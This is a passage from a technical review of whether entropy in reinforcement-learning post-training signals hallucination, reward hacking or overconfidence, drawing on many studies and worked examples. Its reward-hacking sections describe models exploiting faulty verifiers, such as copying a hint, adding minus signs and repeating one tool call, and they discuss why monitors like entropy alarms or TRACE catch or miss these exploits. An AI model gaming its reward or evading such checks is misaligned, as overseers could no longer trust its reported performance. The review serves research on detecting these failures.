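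Their remedy, FSPO, checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. It rewards supported sentences and penalises contradicted ones, regardless of whether the final answer is correct. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way raised truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, and the method beat ordinary GRPO on a second hallucination test. This is good evidence that checking facts during training helps. The main experiments didn't measure entropy or gradient variance, so they don't show that either caused the original hallucinations.

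Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning increases hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews both sides. One group found that supervised tuning followed by RLVR reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that hallucination increased even after supervised tuning.

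### Entropy over meanings

The evidence that entropy detects hallucination is much stronger when researchers calculate it separately for each question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy for this purpose in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question, usually ten, and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy across these groups. It extends answer entropy to free text, where the same answer can be worded differently.

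Suppose ten sampled answers are all worded differently, but seven mean one thing and three mean another. Entropy over the exact texts is 2.30 nats, while semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten meant the same thing, semantic entropy would be zero. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

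Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as false answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from token-sequence probabilities, without grouping answers by meaning, averaged 0.691. Training systems log something closer to this second measure, so they lose some of the useful signal even before averaging over questions.

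Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, because a unanimous wrong answer has the same zero entropy as a unanimous right one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all agreed with the model's most likely answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy separated varying errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. Values can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary across samples, while self-consistent errors by definition do not.

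Larger models made fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed stable or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding information from a second model's internal activations. Different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did.

### How reinforcement learning affects the detector

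Reinforcement learning could make a model that gives varying wrong answers to a question give the same one each time. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a binary reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree, so a model can learn to repeat one of them. To test whether this happens, they trained on HotpotQA, calculated confidence from semantic entropy before and after RLVR, and averaged the results over HotpotQA and three other datasets.

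| Model family | ECE before → after RLVR | AUROC before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 → 0.186 | 0.747 → 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 → 0.258 | 0.788 → 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 → 0.206 | 0.743 → 0.748 |

On average, semantic entropy was about as useful after training as before, but some individual results changed more. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809 on the training task but fell from 0.736 to 0.696 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. Semantic entropy may therefore become a worse detector on subjects outside the training data even when its average performance is stable.

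The researchers' own reward favours agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. A wrong answer that matches three of the seven others in its group earns 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 for this component, and one that matches none earns 1. The method raised average AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.87. Because it makes wrong answers more varied and correct ones less so, overall entropy could rise or fall as detection improves.

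Other kinds of post-training can damage semantic entropy more. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a model trained to follow human preferences. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy gave no information. Token entropy was still somewhat informative on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.603, but its AUROC over the whole test was only 0.52. In one sequence of models, Liu traced most of the loss of variety to DPO. In another sequence, which ended with DPO and RLVR, only 0.5% of questions gave a single group, so these results don't show that RLVR causes the loss.

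*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can entrench errors. After training had reinforced a hallucination, models became less likely to choose "None of the above" on multiple-choice questions about it. Later checkpoints retained these hallucinations about as well as earlier checkpoints did, and a KL penalty did not prevent the problem. The hardest training questions contributed most to it. If a model gives a memorised hallucination in every sample, semantic entropy will not detect it.

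### From one question to a whole training run

The success of semantic entropy does not justify an alarm based on falling policy entropy. Researchers use semantic entropy to compare questions within one model, and they treat high values as the warning. A training alarm would require comparing the same model at different times and treating low or falling values as the warning. Evidence that uncertain answers are often false does not show that a model hallucinates more as its uncertainty declines.

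Averaging also hides which questions the model is uncertain about. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly with zero semantic entropy and gets 50 others wrong with 1.5 nats each, for an average of 0.75 nats. If it learns the right answers to 25 of the questions it got wrong, with zero entropy on each, the average falls to 0.375. The average falls by the same amount if the model instead settles on one wrong answer to each of those 25 questions. Semantic entropy still separates right from wrong answers perfectly in the first case, but its AUROC falls to 0.75 in the second because half of the errors now have zero entropy, like the correct answers.

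Even within a single response, average entropy can hide signs of hallucination. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) studied models that reason about images. At the start of a hallucination, token entropy jumped by an average of 0.245, compared with 0.012 in responses without one, and then dropped sharply. Hallucinated responses also had longer stretches of low entropy. The jump raises a response's mean entropy and the low stretches lower it, so the mean may not be unusual.

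A fall in semantic entropy can still be useful if engineers measure it on the same factual questions throughout training. If semantic entropy falls but accuracy does not improve, this suggests that the model is repeating its errors more consistently and that the detector will soon miss more of them. The calculation is practical, since *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) already computes semantic entropy for every training question to sort the questions by difficulty. For monitoring, the question set would also need unanswerable items, and engineers would have to count refusals and unanimous wrong answers separately. Those counts measure the two failures directly, which policy entropy on mathematics problems does not do.

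## Whether entropy warns of reward hacking

Reward hacking is harder to notice than hallucination because it raises the average reward, which engineers are trying to increase. If a verifier (the program that checks answers) accepts some wrong responses, training makes those responses more common. Entropy may not reveal this, because reinforcing an exploit and reinforcing a correct solution both concentrate probability on rewarded responses, so both can lower entropy.

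### Why an exploit might narrow the policy

Entropy might help reveal reward hacking because many exploits are more uniform than the work they replace. An exploit that works on every problem can be repeated unchanged, whereas honest solutions have to differ. Suppose an agent that makes slide presentations has five tools and uses them equally often, so its choice of tool has an entropy of 1.61 nats. If it learns to earn full reward by calling one tool repeatedly, that entropy drops to zero. A proper presentation needs several tools, so a sudden drop would be a good reason to read some of the agent's responses.

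But the logged average entropy might barely change. If the agent makes ten tool calls in a response of 2,000 tokens, losing all the entropy in those choices lowers the average by only 0.008 nats. A count of tool calls would show the change much more clearly.

Some exploits don't narrow the policy at all. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems with a deliberately faulty reward that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. Under this reward, a model that chose uniformly at random among 100 negative numbers would earn full reward with an answer entropy of 4.61 nats, while a model that solved every problem would have an answer entropy of zero. The larger models reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. This changes one token in a long response, so average entropy would probably be about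 the same as in honest training.

### Reward up, correctness down

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) designed a task in which they could count every hack. The model had to produce a 12-digit answer by replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error before it, so copying the hint earned the reward even though the answer was wrong. The researchers first taught Qwen2-0.5B to produce a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

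On test problems, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five training runs. The researchers also trained the same starting model with audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct, and corrected each update to lower the probability of the hacks that the audits found. The last column of the table is the entropy over the three kinds of outcome, calculated from the other columns.

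| Training | Correct (%) | Hacks (%) | Rejected (%) | Entropy over outcomes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5 | 39.1 | 30.5 | 1.09 |
| GRPO | 2.2 | 97.2 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| GRPO with audits | 97.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.15 |

Entropy over outcomes falls by almost the same amount in both runs, although one model ends up nearly always wrong and the other nearly always right. Moya and colleagues did not report policy entropy for this experiment. It could have differed between the runs for reasons that these three categories don't capture, for instance if copying the hint took fewer tokens than working through the rules.

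The experiment makes hacking unusually easy because the researchers taught the model the exploit beforehand. An exploit's initial frequency affects what happens next. Correctness equals the acceptance rate times the share of accepted responses that are correct. If acceptance rises from 70% to 80% while hacks grow from 50% to 52% of accepted responses, correctness rises from 35% to 38%. If hacks grow to 60% instead, correctness falls to 32%.

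In simulations of a much simpler policy, correctness improved throughout when hacks started at 10% of accepted responses and declined throughout when they started at 50%. When they started at 30%, correctness first improved and then declined, while the reward rose the whole time. A useful alarm would therefore have to distinguish these two phases of the same run, even though training concentrates probability on accepted responses in both.

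### What the training log cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that this problem has no general solution within the training log. The same training process can be judged by two standards of correctness: under one, every response that the verifier accepts is correct, and under the other, some accepted responses are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's rewards, so the prompts, responses, rewards, gradients and token probabilities have the same distribution under both standards. An alarm calculated from these records must therefore go off equally often whether or not the model is hacking, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. This result applies to policy entropy because it is a function of the token probabilities.

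Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A program that sorts the list but drops duplicates passes every test. This is a hack only if the user wanted duplicates kept, and the training log would be the same either way.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for all possible standards of correctness, so it doesn't rule out a useful correlation in a particular setting. If an engineer knows that most exploits of a certain test suite are short and repetitive, a sudden fall in entropy is some evidence of hacking. But this evidence depends on knowing what exploits are typical, and it would mislead if the model found an unusual exploit or learned a legitimate solution that was also short and repetitive.

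### Exploits that work on many problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that whether an exploit works on a single problem or on nearly all of them affects how it grows. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong two-digit answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the number of verifier errors constant.

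Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were hacks, averaged over problems. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5% and raised true accuracy to 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, hacks averaged 16.0% of accepted answers after training, and true accuracy averaged 84.0%. The share of hacks ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, with a median below the starting share. When the problems had the same wrong answer and the learning rate was tripled, the share of hacks rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

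Problems that share a wrong answer affect each other because they all update the same network. Training on a problem where that answer is accepted makes it more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer almost disappeared.

In a simplified version of the researchers' analysis, training strengthens an exploit when the fraction of problems that accept the wrong answer exceeds the model's current pass rate, and weakens it when the pass rate is higher. If half the problems accept the wrong answer, training strengthens the exploit at a pass rate of 40% and weakens it at 60%. An exploit can therefore grow early in training and shrink later even if entropy falls steadily. They caution that this describes only one of several influences between problems, and that others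 are about as large.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. One removed the shared answer and the other removed all the individual ones, and each eliminated 64 errors. The verifier's reward ended at 0.973 or higher in both cases, and neither reward curve would have alerted an engineer. But true accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate.

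Li, Pandey and Chen did not report policy entropy, although they could obtain it from the probabilities they calculated for every possible response throughout training. For their task, the entropy of the model's answers pooled across all 64 problems may be a better measure of narrowing. This pooled entropy would be 3.36 nats if the model always gave the correct product, because the products differ, and zero if it always gave the shared wrong answer. Policy entropy is zero in both cases because it measures uncertainty within each response and ignores variety between problems. A pooled measure could therefore reveal an exploit that looks the same on every problem, but not one that takes a different form on each.

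### Rewarding certainty itself

In some training methods, the model can hack entropy directly. Several methods avoid the need for known answers or tests by rewarding the model for being certain, on the assumption that its more certain responses are more often right. Entropy minimisation uses minus the average token entropy as the reward. A method called Intuitor uses self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is:

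self-certainty at one position = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)

In the example about the capital of Australia, changing the three probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 raises self-certainty from 0.32 to 1.98. Like entropy, self-certainty doesn't depend on which token is correct.

Self-certainty also has no upper limit. Reducing the probabilities of the two unlikely tokens from 0.01 to 0.001 each lowers entropy by only another 0.10 nats but raises self-certainty to 3.51. Training can therefore keep increasing the reward long after one token has nearly all the probability.

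These rewards help at first because a model's common answers tend to be right more often than its rare ones, so accuracy rises as the model gives the common ones more consistently. But training keeps reinforcing the answers the model is already likely to give, including wrong ones.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and policy entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028 nats, while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero, and its entropy dropped from 0.072 nats at step 20 to 0.016 at step 40.

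The final entropy alone would not have identified these runs as failures, because similar values can accompany either learning or complete collapse. Standard GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch also ended at 0.018 nats, yet it more than doubled accuracy. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ.

The collapsed model answered one problem incorrectly with an average self-certainty of 101.6, while its best checkpoint had solved the same problem correctly with an average of 93.7. The problem required the proper divisors of 284, which are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. The collapsed model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list and repeatedly confirmed the incomplete list. Repeated checks are easy to predict, so they can raise average certainty without correcting errors.

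### A model of early gains and later collapse

Lu and colleagues prove that a certainty reward can cause this pattern even when every update is limited in size. In their example, a model's first token leads to one of three branches. The least certain branch has a starting probability of 0.80 and leads to a wrong answer, the middle one starts at 0.19 and leads to the right answer, and the most certain one starts at 0.01 and leads to another wrong answer. Training multiplies their relative weights by 1, exp(θ) and exp(2θ), in that order, where θ grows without limit. The table follows from these formulas.

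| θ | Least certain branch (wrong) | Middle branch (right) | Most certain branch (wrong) | Average token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 6 | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Accuracy first rises because the middle branch gains on the least certain one, then falls because the most certain branch overtakes both. Most of the drop in entropy comes after accuracy has peaked, so an engineer who knew how the branches worked could use that drop to decide when to stop training. But the reward doesn't depend on correctness, so if the most certain branch led to the right answer, training would produce the same entropy curve while accuracy rose from 1% towards 100%.

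### Certainty rewards on code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found early gains and later losses on programming problems too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with four certainty rewards and compared the results with GRPO using real program tests. The four rewards were entropy minimisation, self-certainty, the average log-probability of the tokens written, and the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position. Entropy minimisation reached 16.6% on the LiveCodeBench programming test after about 30 steps, while GRPO reached 15.4% after 100. All four certainty rewards then stopped helping or made the model worse.

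The models made their own text predictable in two ways. Some wrote very short responses with little reasoning, while others wrote up to the limit of about 8,200 tokens. The table gives the final state of several runs. Trajectory entropy is based on the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

| Reward | Passes over each batch | Tokens per response | Trajectory entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
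| Entropy minimisation | 3 | 8,174 | 0.007 | 8.3 |
| Probability gap | 1 | 8,180 | 0.005 | 13.3 |
| Log-probability | 1 | 8,000 | 0.006 | 13.9 |
| Probability gap | 3 | 8,150 | 0.014 | 14.2 |
| Log-probability | 3 | 1,340 | 0.047 | 13.2 |
| Log-probability with KL penalty | 1 | 1,170 | 0.145 | 14.2 |
| Probability gap with KL penalty | 1 | 1,170 | 0.318 | 14.1 |
| GRPO with program tests | 1 | 5,300 | 0.92 | 15.4 |
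| GRPO with program tests, different clipping | 3 | 3,600 | 0.66 | 17.7 |

Entropy distinguishes runs trained with certainty rewards from GRPO runs, but it is a poor measure of how much damage those rewards did. The three runs with the lowest entropy ended with accuracies from 8.3% to 13.9%, and two runs that both ended at 14.2% accuracy differed tenfold in entropy. Of the two GRPO runs, the more accurate one had lower entropy. Certainty rewards are meant to lower entropy, so an alarm triggered by any fall would go off as soon as training started to have its intended effect.

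An alarm triggered only by a large fall in entropy might come too late. With the probability-gap reward, accuracy peaked at around step 40. Trajectory entropy was about 1.05 at the start of training and still between 0.76 and 0.80 when the researchers switched from this reward to GRPO at step 50. When they switched at step 105 instead, it was only about 0.13. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come after accuracy peaked, as in the three-branch example.

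The delay can matter because later training doesn't always repair the damage. Forty steps of GRPO brought the self-certainty model to 15.1% accuracy when they began at step 50, but only to 12.0% when they began at step 105. After entropy minimisation, the same two starting points led to accuracies of 15.1% and 14.8%.

Filtering responses by entropy did not prevent the decline either. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, Lu and colleagues added several filters to Intuitor. Without a filter, accuracy peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. When they kept only responses with entropy of at least 0.08, accuracy peaked at 66.7% and ended at 61.4%, slightly below the 61.8% from discarding responses at random. Keeping only responses of at least 550 tokens worked better, with a final accuracy of 65.2%. A filter changes which responses the model learns from, so this doesn't directly test entropy as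 a signal to stop, but it shows that keeping the less certain responses is not enough to preserve accuracy.

The researchers' own method divides each response's tokens into ten bands, from most to least certain, and compares responses band by band. A response beats another if it is more certain in at least eight bands, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Very short responses are ineligible. The method ended at 72.7%, close to its peak of 73.4%. A response can no longer earn a reward just because a few very certain passages raise its average, but the model could still be certain of a wrong answer in every band.

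### Measuring effort instead of entropy

Other signals are based on a specific feature of hacking. Wang and colleagues assume that an exploit takes less work than the intended task. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's reasoning at several points, forces it to answer, and measures the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning used.

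Suppose a model that solves a problem honestly would earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Its score is the area under the straight lines joining these points, which is 0.23. A model that has found the answer hidden in the prompt might earn 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.93. Its full reasoning could look just as careful, but most of that reasoning isn't needed to earn the reward.

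In one experiment with TRACE, the researchers disguised the correct answer as a problem number in the prompt. TRACE scores rose sharply when a model began to use this loophole and stayed flat in a model trained without it. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting model changed similarly in both models. This is a reason for caution about general training curves, because KL divergence, like entropy, describes how the distribution changes, and it failed to distinguish the model that hacked from the one that did not.

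The researchers set the detection threshold at the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. On mathematics, TRACE came close to a perfect F1 of 1, while the score for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1.

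TRACE uses only the model and the faulty reward, so the theorem about training logs applies to it too. It can still succeed because it assumes that exploits take less reasoning than the real task, which adds information that the log lacks. If an exploit takes as much reasoning as the real task, as when a program carefully solves a slightly wrong problem, TRACE has little to detect. The method also needs visible reasoning, and in one coding experiment the smallest model learned to skip its reasoning entirely. The threshold assumes that the starting model doesn't hack, but in the digit-replacement task, 56% of accepted responses were already hacks before GRPO.

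None of the experiments described here on faulty verifiers or certainty rewards measured how early entropy alone gives warning or how often it raises false alarms. The rule that gave early warning of three collapses in agents rewarded for predicting what happens next combined entropy with two other conditions, so its success doesn't show that entropy alone would have been enough.

Checking accepted responses against a better standard avoids the need for such assumptions. If 10% of accepted responses are hacks, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are hacks, a similar chance requires a sample of about 300. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of accepted responses and reached 95.2% correctness with an average of only 72 audits per run. Those audits were always right, but on real tasks a person or a stricter set of tests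 may miss the same errors as the verifier.

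## Whether an alarm level for entropy can be set

An entropy alarm needs only a threshold in the logging code, whereas auditing responses takes people or a second set of tests. But the threshold is hard to choose. Some researchers recommend specific values, mostly to catch runs that stop learning. Their experiments measured accuracy and reward, not calibration, so a value that catches those runs may still fail to warn of overconfidence.

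### The case for a healthy band

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends intervening when average token entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row. Verma describes a healthy range of entropy, below which output becomes repetitive and above which it becomes incoherent.

The band comes largely from five versions of a search agent, a Qwen3-4B model that answers questions by querying Wikipedia. The first version had no entropy control. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, the responses in each group became alike, and learning stalled. If the decline was steady, entropy crossed 0.10 at about step 186. The second version added an entropy bonus, which drove entropy up until the output was noise. The third used a smaller bonus, which only slowed the rise. The fourth raised the upper clipping limit, which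 delayed the collapse. The fifth used Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov. Its entropy rose and fell in shrinking swings, reached about 0.73, and then declined slowly towards 0.64 by step 750.

These numbers don't define a single healthy range, even for this agent. The first version started at 0.188, and the fifth version's healthy range is more than three times that, so an engineer who had taken 0.188 as normal would have mistaken the successful run for an entropy explosion. The evidence that the slow decline was harmless is also weak. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points on two question sets, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three more correct answers on one set and two on the other. When Verma retested the step-750 model on 500 questions per set, it scored 55.6% instead of 66.7% on the first and 35.0% instead of 41.7% on the second.

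Petrenko and colleagues argue more broadly that engineers should monitor and control entropy throughout training. They built two controllers that steer entropy towards a target. REPO changes the advantages, and ADAPO adjusts the upper and lower clipping limits. Models trained with these methods performed better and could still learn when moved to a new environment. These results are a good reason to preserve exploration, but they don't identify an entropy level below which confidence becomes unjustified.

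Verma's own runs include exceptions in both directions. In one series on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. A rule based only on entropy would have stopped one of these runs while it was still improving on validation problems, and that run was the best of the series. In a mathematics experiment on Qwen3-14B, entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 and reward reached about 0.8, which the guide treats as ideal, but the model's accuracy on AIME problems in its extended reasoning mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%.

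### Screening checkpoints before training

Entropy has a more specific use in choosing which checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, gave two code models between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of supervised tuning, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with groups of eight responses and three random seeds. Every 50 steps they tested the models on 40 programming problems. Pass@1 allows one attempt per problem, and pass@10 allows ten.

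| Model | Epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
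| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

The Qwen checkpoint that started with the highest pass@1 did worst in reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that the learning signal disappeared. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all eight responses in a group earn the same reward with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, and the group then provides no learning signal. This happens more than half the time when p is below 0.083. The most heavily tuned Qwen checkpoint started well above that threshold, but by step 200 of one run its pass@1 had dropped to 0.020, where 85% of groups provide no signal. The DeepSeek runs started with pass@1 at least four times the threshold and did not fail.

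Entropy predicted failed learning here, not miscalibration. Aphale and Liu didn't compare confidence with accuracy, and a model can stop learning whether or not its confidence is justified. Pass@1 predicted failed learning better than entropy did. On the Qwen runs, its rank correlation with peak pass@10 was −0.75, compared with +0.69 for entropy, and the number of epochs alone predicts the order of the five averages perfectly. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a second evaluation with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch one, a gap of 4 points instead of 33.

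The researchers suggest treating a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. On the seed they used to set this cut-off, it flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the second-best peak, and passed the 3.8-epoch one, which had the second-worst. They still recommend the 1.9-epoch checkpoint in the end. For DeepSeek, no average fell below the cut-off. But the 5.8-epoch average was 0.185 with a range of 0.044 across three seeds, so at least one seed started below 0.18, and those runs did well. The researchers say the cut-offs apply only to the Qwen series, although Aphale and Liu present 0.18 as general advice in their conference slides.

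The second rule stops a run if entropy drops by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the computation. It caught the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, whose entropy fell by 64%, but missed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, whose entropy fell by only 28%. Ordinary tests at steps 100 and 150 might have revealed the problem in the 5.8-epoch run just as early, because its pass@10 had peaked at step 50 and was falling steeply by step 200.

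Raising entropy artificially didn't help. The researchers retuned the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct token to all the others in the vocabulary. Pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, but peak pass@10 was only 0.214, the lowest in the study. The added entropy came from spreading probability over arbitrary tokens rather than plausible alternative solutions.

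### Good runs with low entropy and poor runs with high entropy

A successful method can lower entropy by design. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to complete tasks that require several calls to external tools. They first tuned the model on successful and failed attempts, with a marker in each prompt showing whether the attempt that followed was a success or a failure. During reinforcement learning, they randomly assigned one of the two markers to each response in a group, so that the group would contain both good and bad attempts. The table compares this method with three alternatives, with entropy averaged over the first and last 70 steps.

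| Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning | Entropy, early → late | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With markers | With markers | 0.079 → 0.037 | 85.00 |
| With markers | Standard GRPO | 0.029 → 0.066 | 73.75 |
| Successful attempts only | Standard GRPO | 0.037 → 0.216 | 48.75 |
| Successful attempts only | With markers | 0.104 → 0.317 | 46.25 |

Among these four runs, the lower the final entropy, the higher the accuracy. Late in training, an alarm set to go off when entropy fell below 0.10 would have gone off in the two best runs but not in the two worst. Each is a single run, so the perfect ordering may be partly due to chance, but the best run alone shows that no one threshold works for every run.

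Low entropy did no harm because the variety came from the prompts. Suppose the model always writes one response after the "high reward" marker and another after the "low reward" marker. Token entropy is zero at every position because it is calculated given the preceding text, which includes the marker. But if each marker appears in half the prompts, the entropy over the two responses is 0.69 nats, and the responses in the group still differ in reward, so the model can learn from them.

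Entropy can also stay high because a model is learning too little. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia with three different rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward required an exact match with the reference answer, while the other two gave partial credit for shared words. One of the partial-credit rewards also gave 0.1 for a well-formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. Entropy declined in five of the six partial-credit runs but ended near its starting value in two of the three exact-match runs. When the researchers compared checkpoints up to step 180, exact match also gave the lowest accuracy at every seed, averaging 27.1%, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the partial-credit rewards.

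The researchers suspect that most exact-match groups scored zero throughout and so produced no update, but they did not log the variation in reward within groups. The entropy difference also appeared late, and was present for only one seed within the first 180 steps. The share of truncated responses distinguished the rewards better. By the end of training, about 1% of responses hit the length limit in the partial-credit runs, compared with 10% to 36% in the exact-match runs. Entropy stayed steady under the worst of the three rewards, so treating steady entropy as a sign of healthy training would have been misleading here.

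### Why the number shifts between setups

The starting level depends heavily on the model and its earlier training. After one epoch of the same supervised tuning, Aphale and Liu's two code models had entropies of 0.227 and 0.399 nats. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, four runs from the same base model had average entropies between 0.029 and 0.104 over their first 70 steps. The starting level also depends on the task. Verma's search agent started at 0.188 and a larger coding agent at 0.42. The guide warns against comparing entropy between different families of runs.

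Temperature also changes the measured entropy without changing the model. If one team's software applies the temperature before calculating entropy and another's doesn't, the teams need different thresholds for the same policy.

The estimator can matter even more. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) describes the entropy that TRL, an open-source training library, logs for GRPO as an average over the tokens of the responses. Aphale and Liu's probe measures entropy only at the first position after the prompt. Their screen averages this over 40 problems, while their monitor during training takes the lowest value among five. For the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, the screen gave 0.120 nats before GRPO and the monitor gave 0.018 at step 10. A cut-off of 0.18 on the screen therefore has no clear equivalent in an ordinary training log.

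Setting the alarm relative to the starting value removes some of these differences. A 50% fall, for instance, is the same whichever units a program uses to report entropy. But a relative alarm still doesn't reliably distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Entropy fell by 63% in Verma's first search agent, which stalled, and by 54% in Zhong and colleagues' best run. Longer responses or an easier mix of questions can also change average entropy by different percentages in different runs.

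### Controlling entropy spoils the signal

If an algorithm holds entropy at 0.2 nats, as Jin and colleagues' controller did in one run, an alarm set at 0.1 nats will never go off, even if calibration gets worse.

Suppose each response has 500 tokens and ends with a yes-or-no answer, and the model is right 70% of the time. At first the model is calibrated, giving its preferred answer a probability of 0.70. Training then raises this probability to 0.99 with no gain in accuracy. The answer's entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.06 nats, which lowers the response's average entropy per token by only 0.001 nats. The controller can offset this by making the wording slightly more varied, so the entropy curve stays at 0.2 while overconfidence grows from zero to 29 percentage points.

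The controller's settings may still be informative even when entropy stays steady. An engineer can log how large an entropy bonus, or how much change in the clipping limits, the controller needs to hold entropy at its target. A rising bonus would show that the reward is pushing harder towards a narrow policy, but not whether the narrowing is justified, since learning correct answers creates the same pressure.

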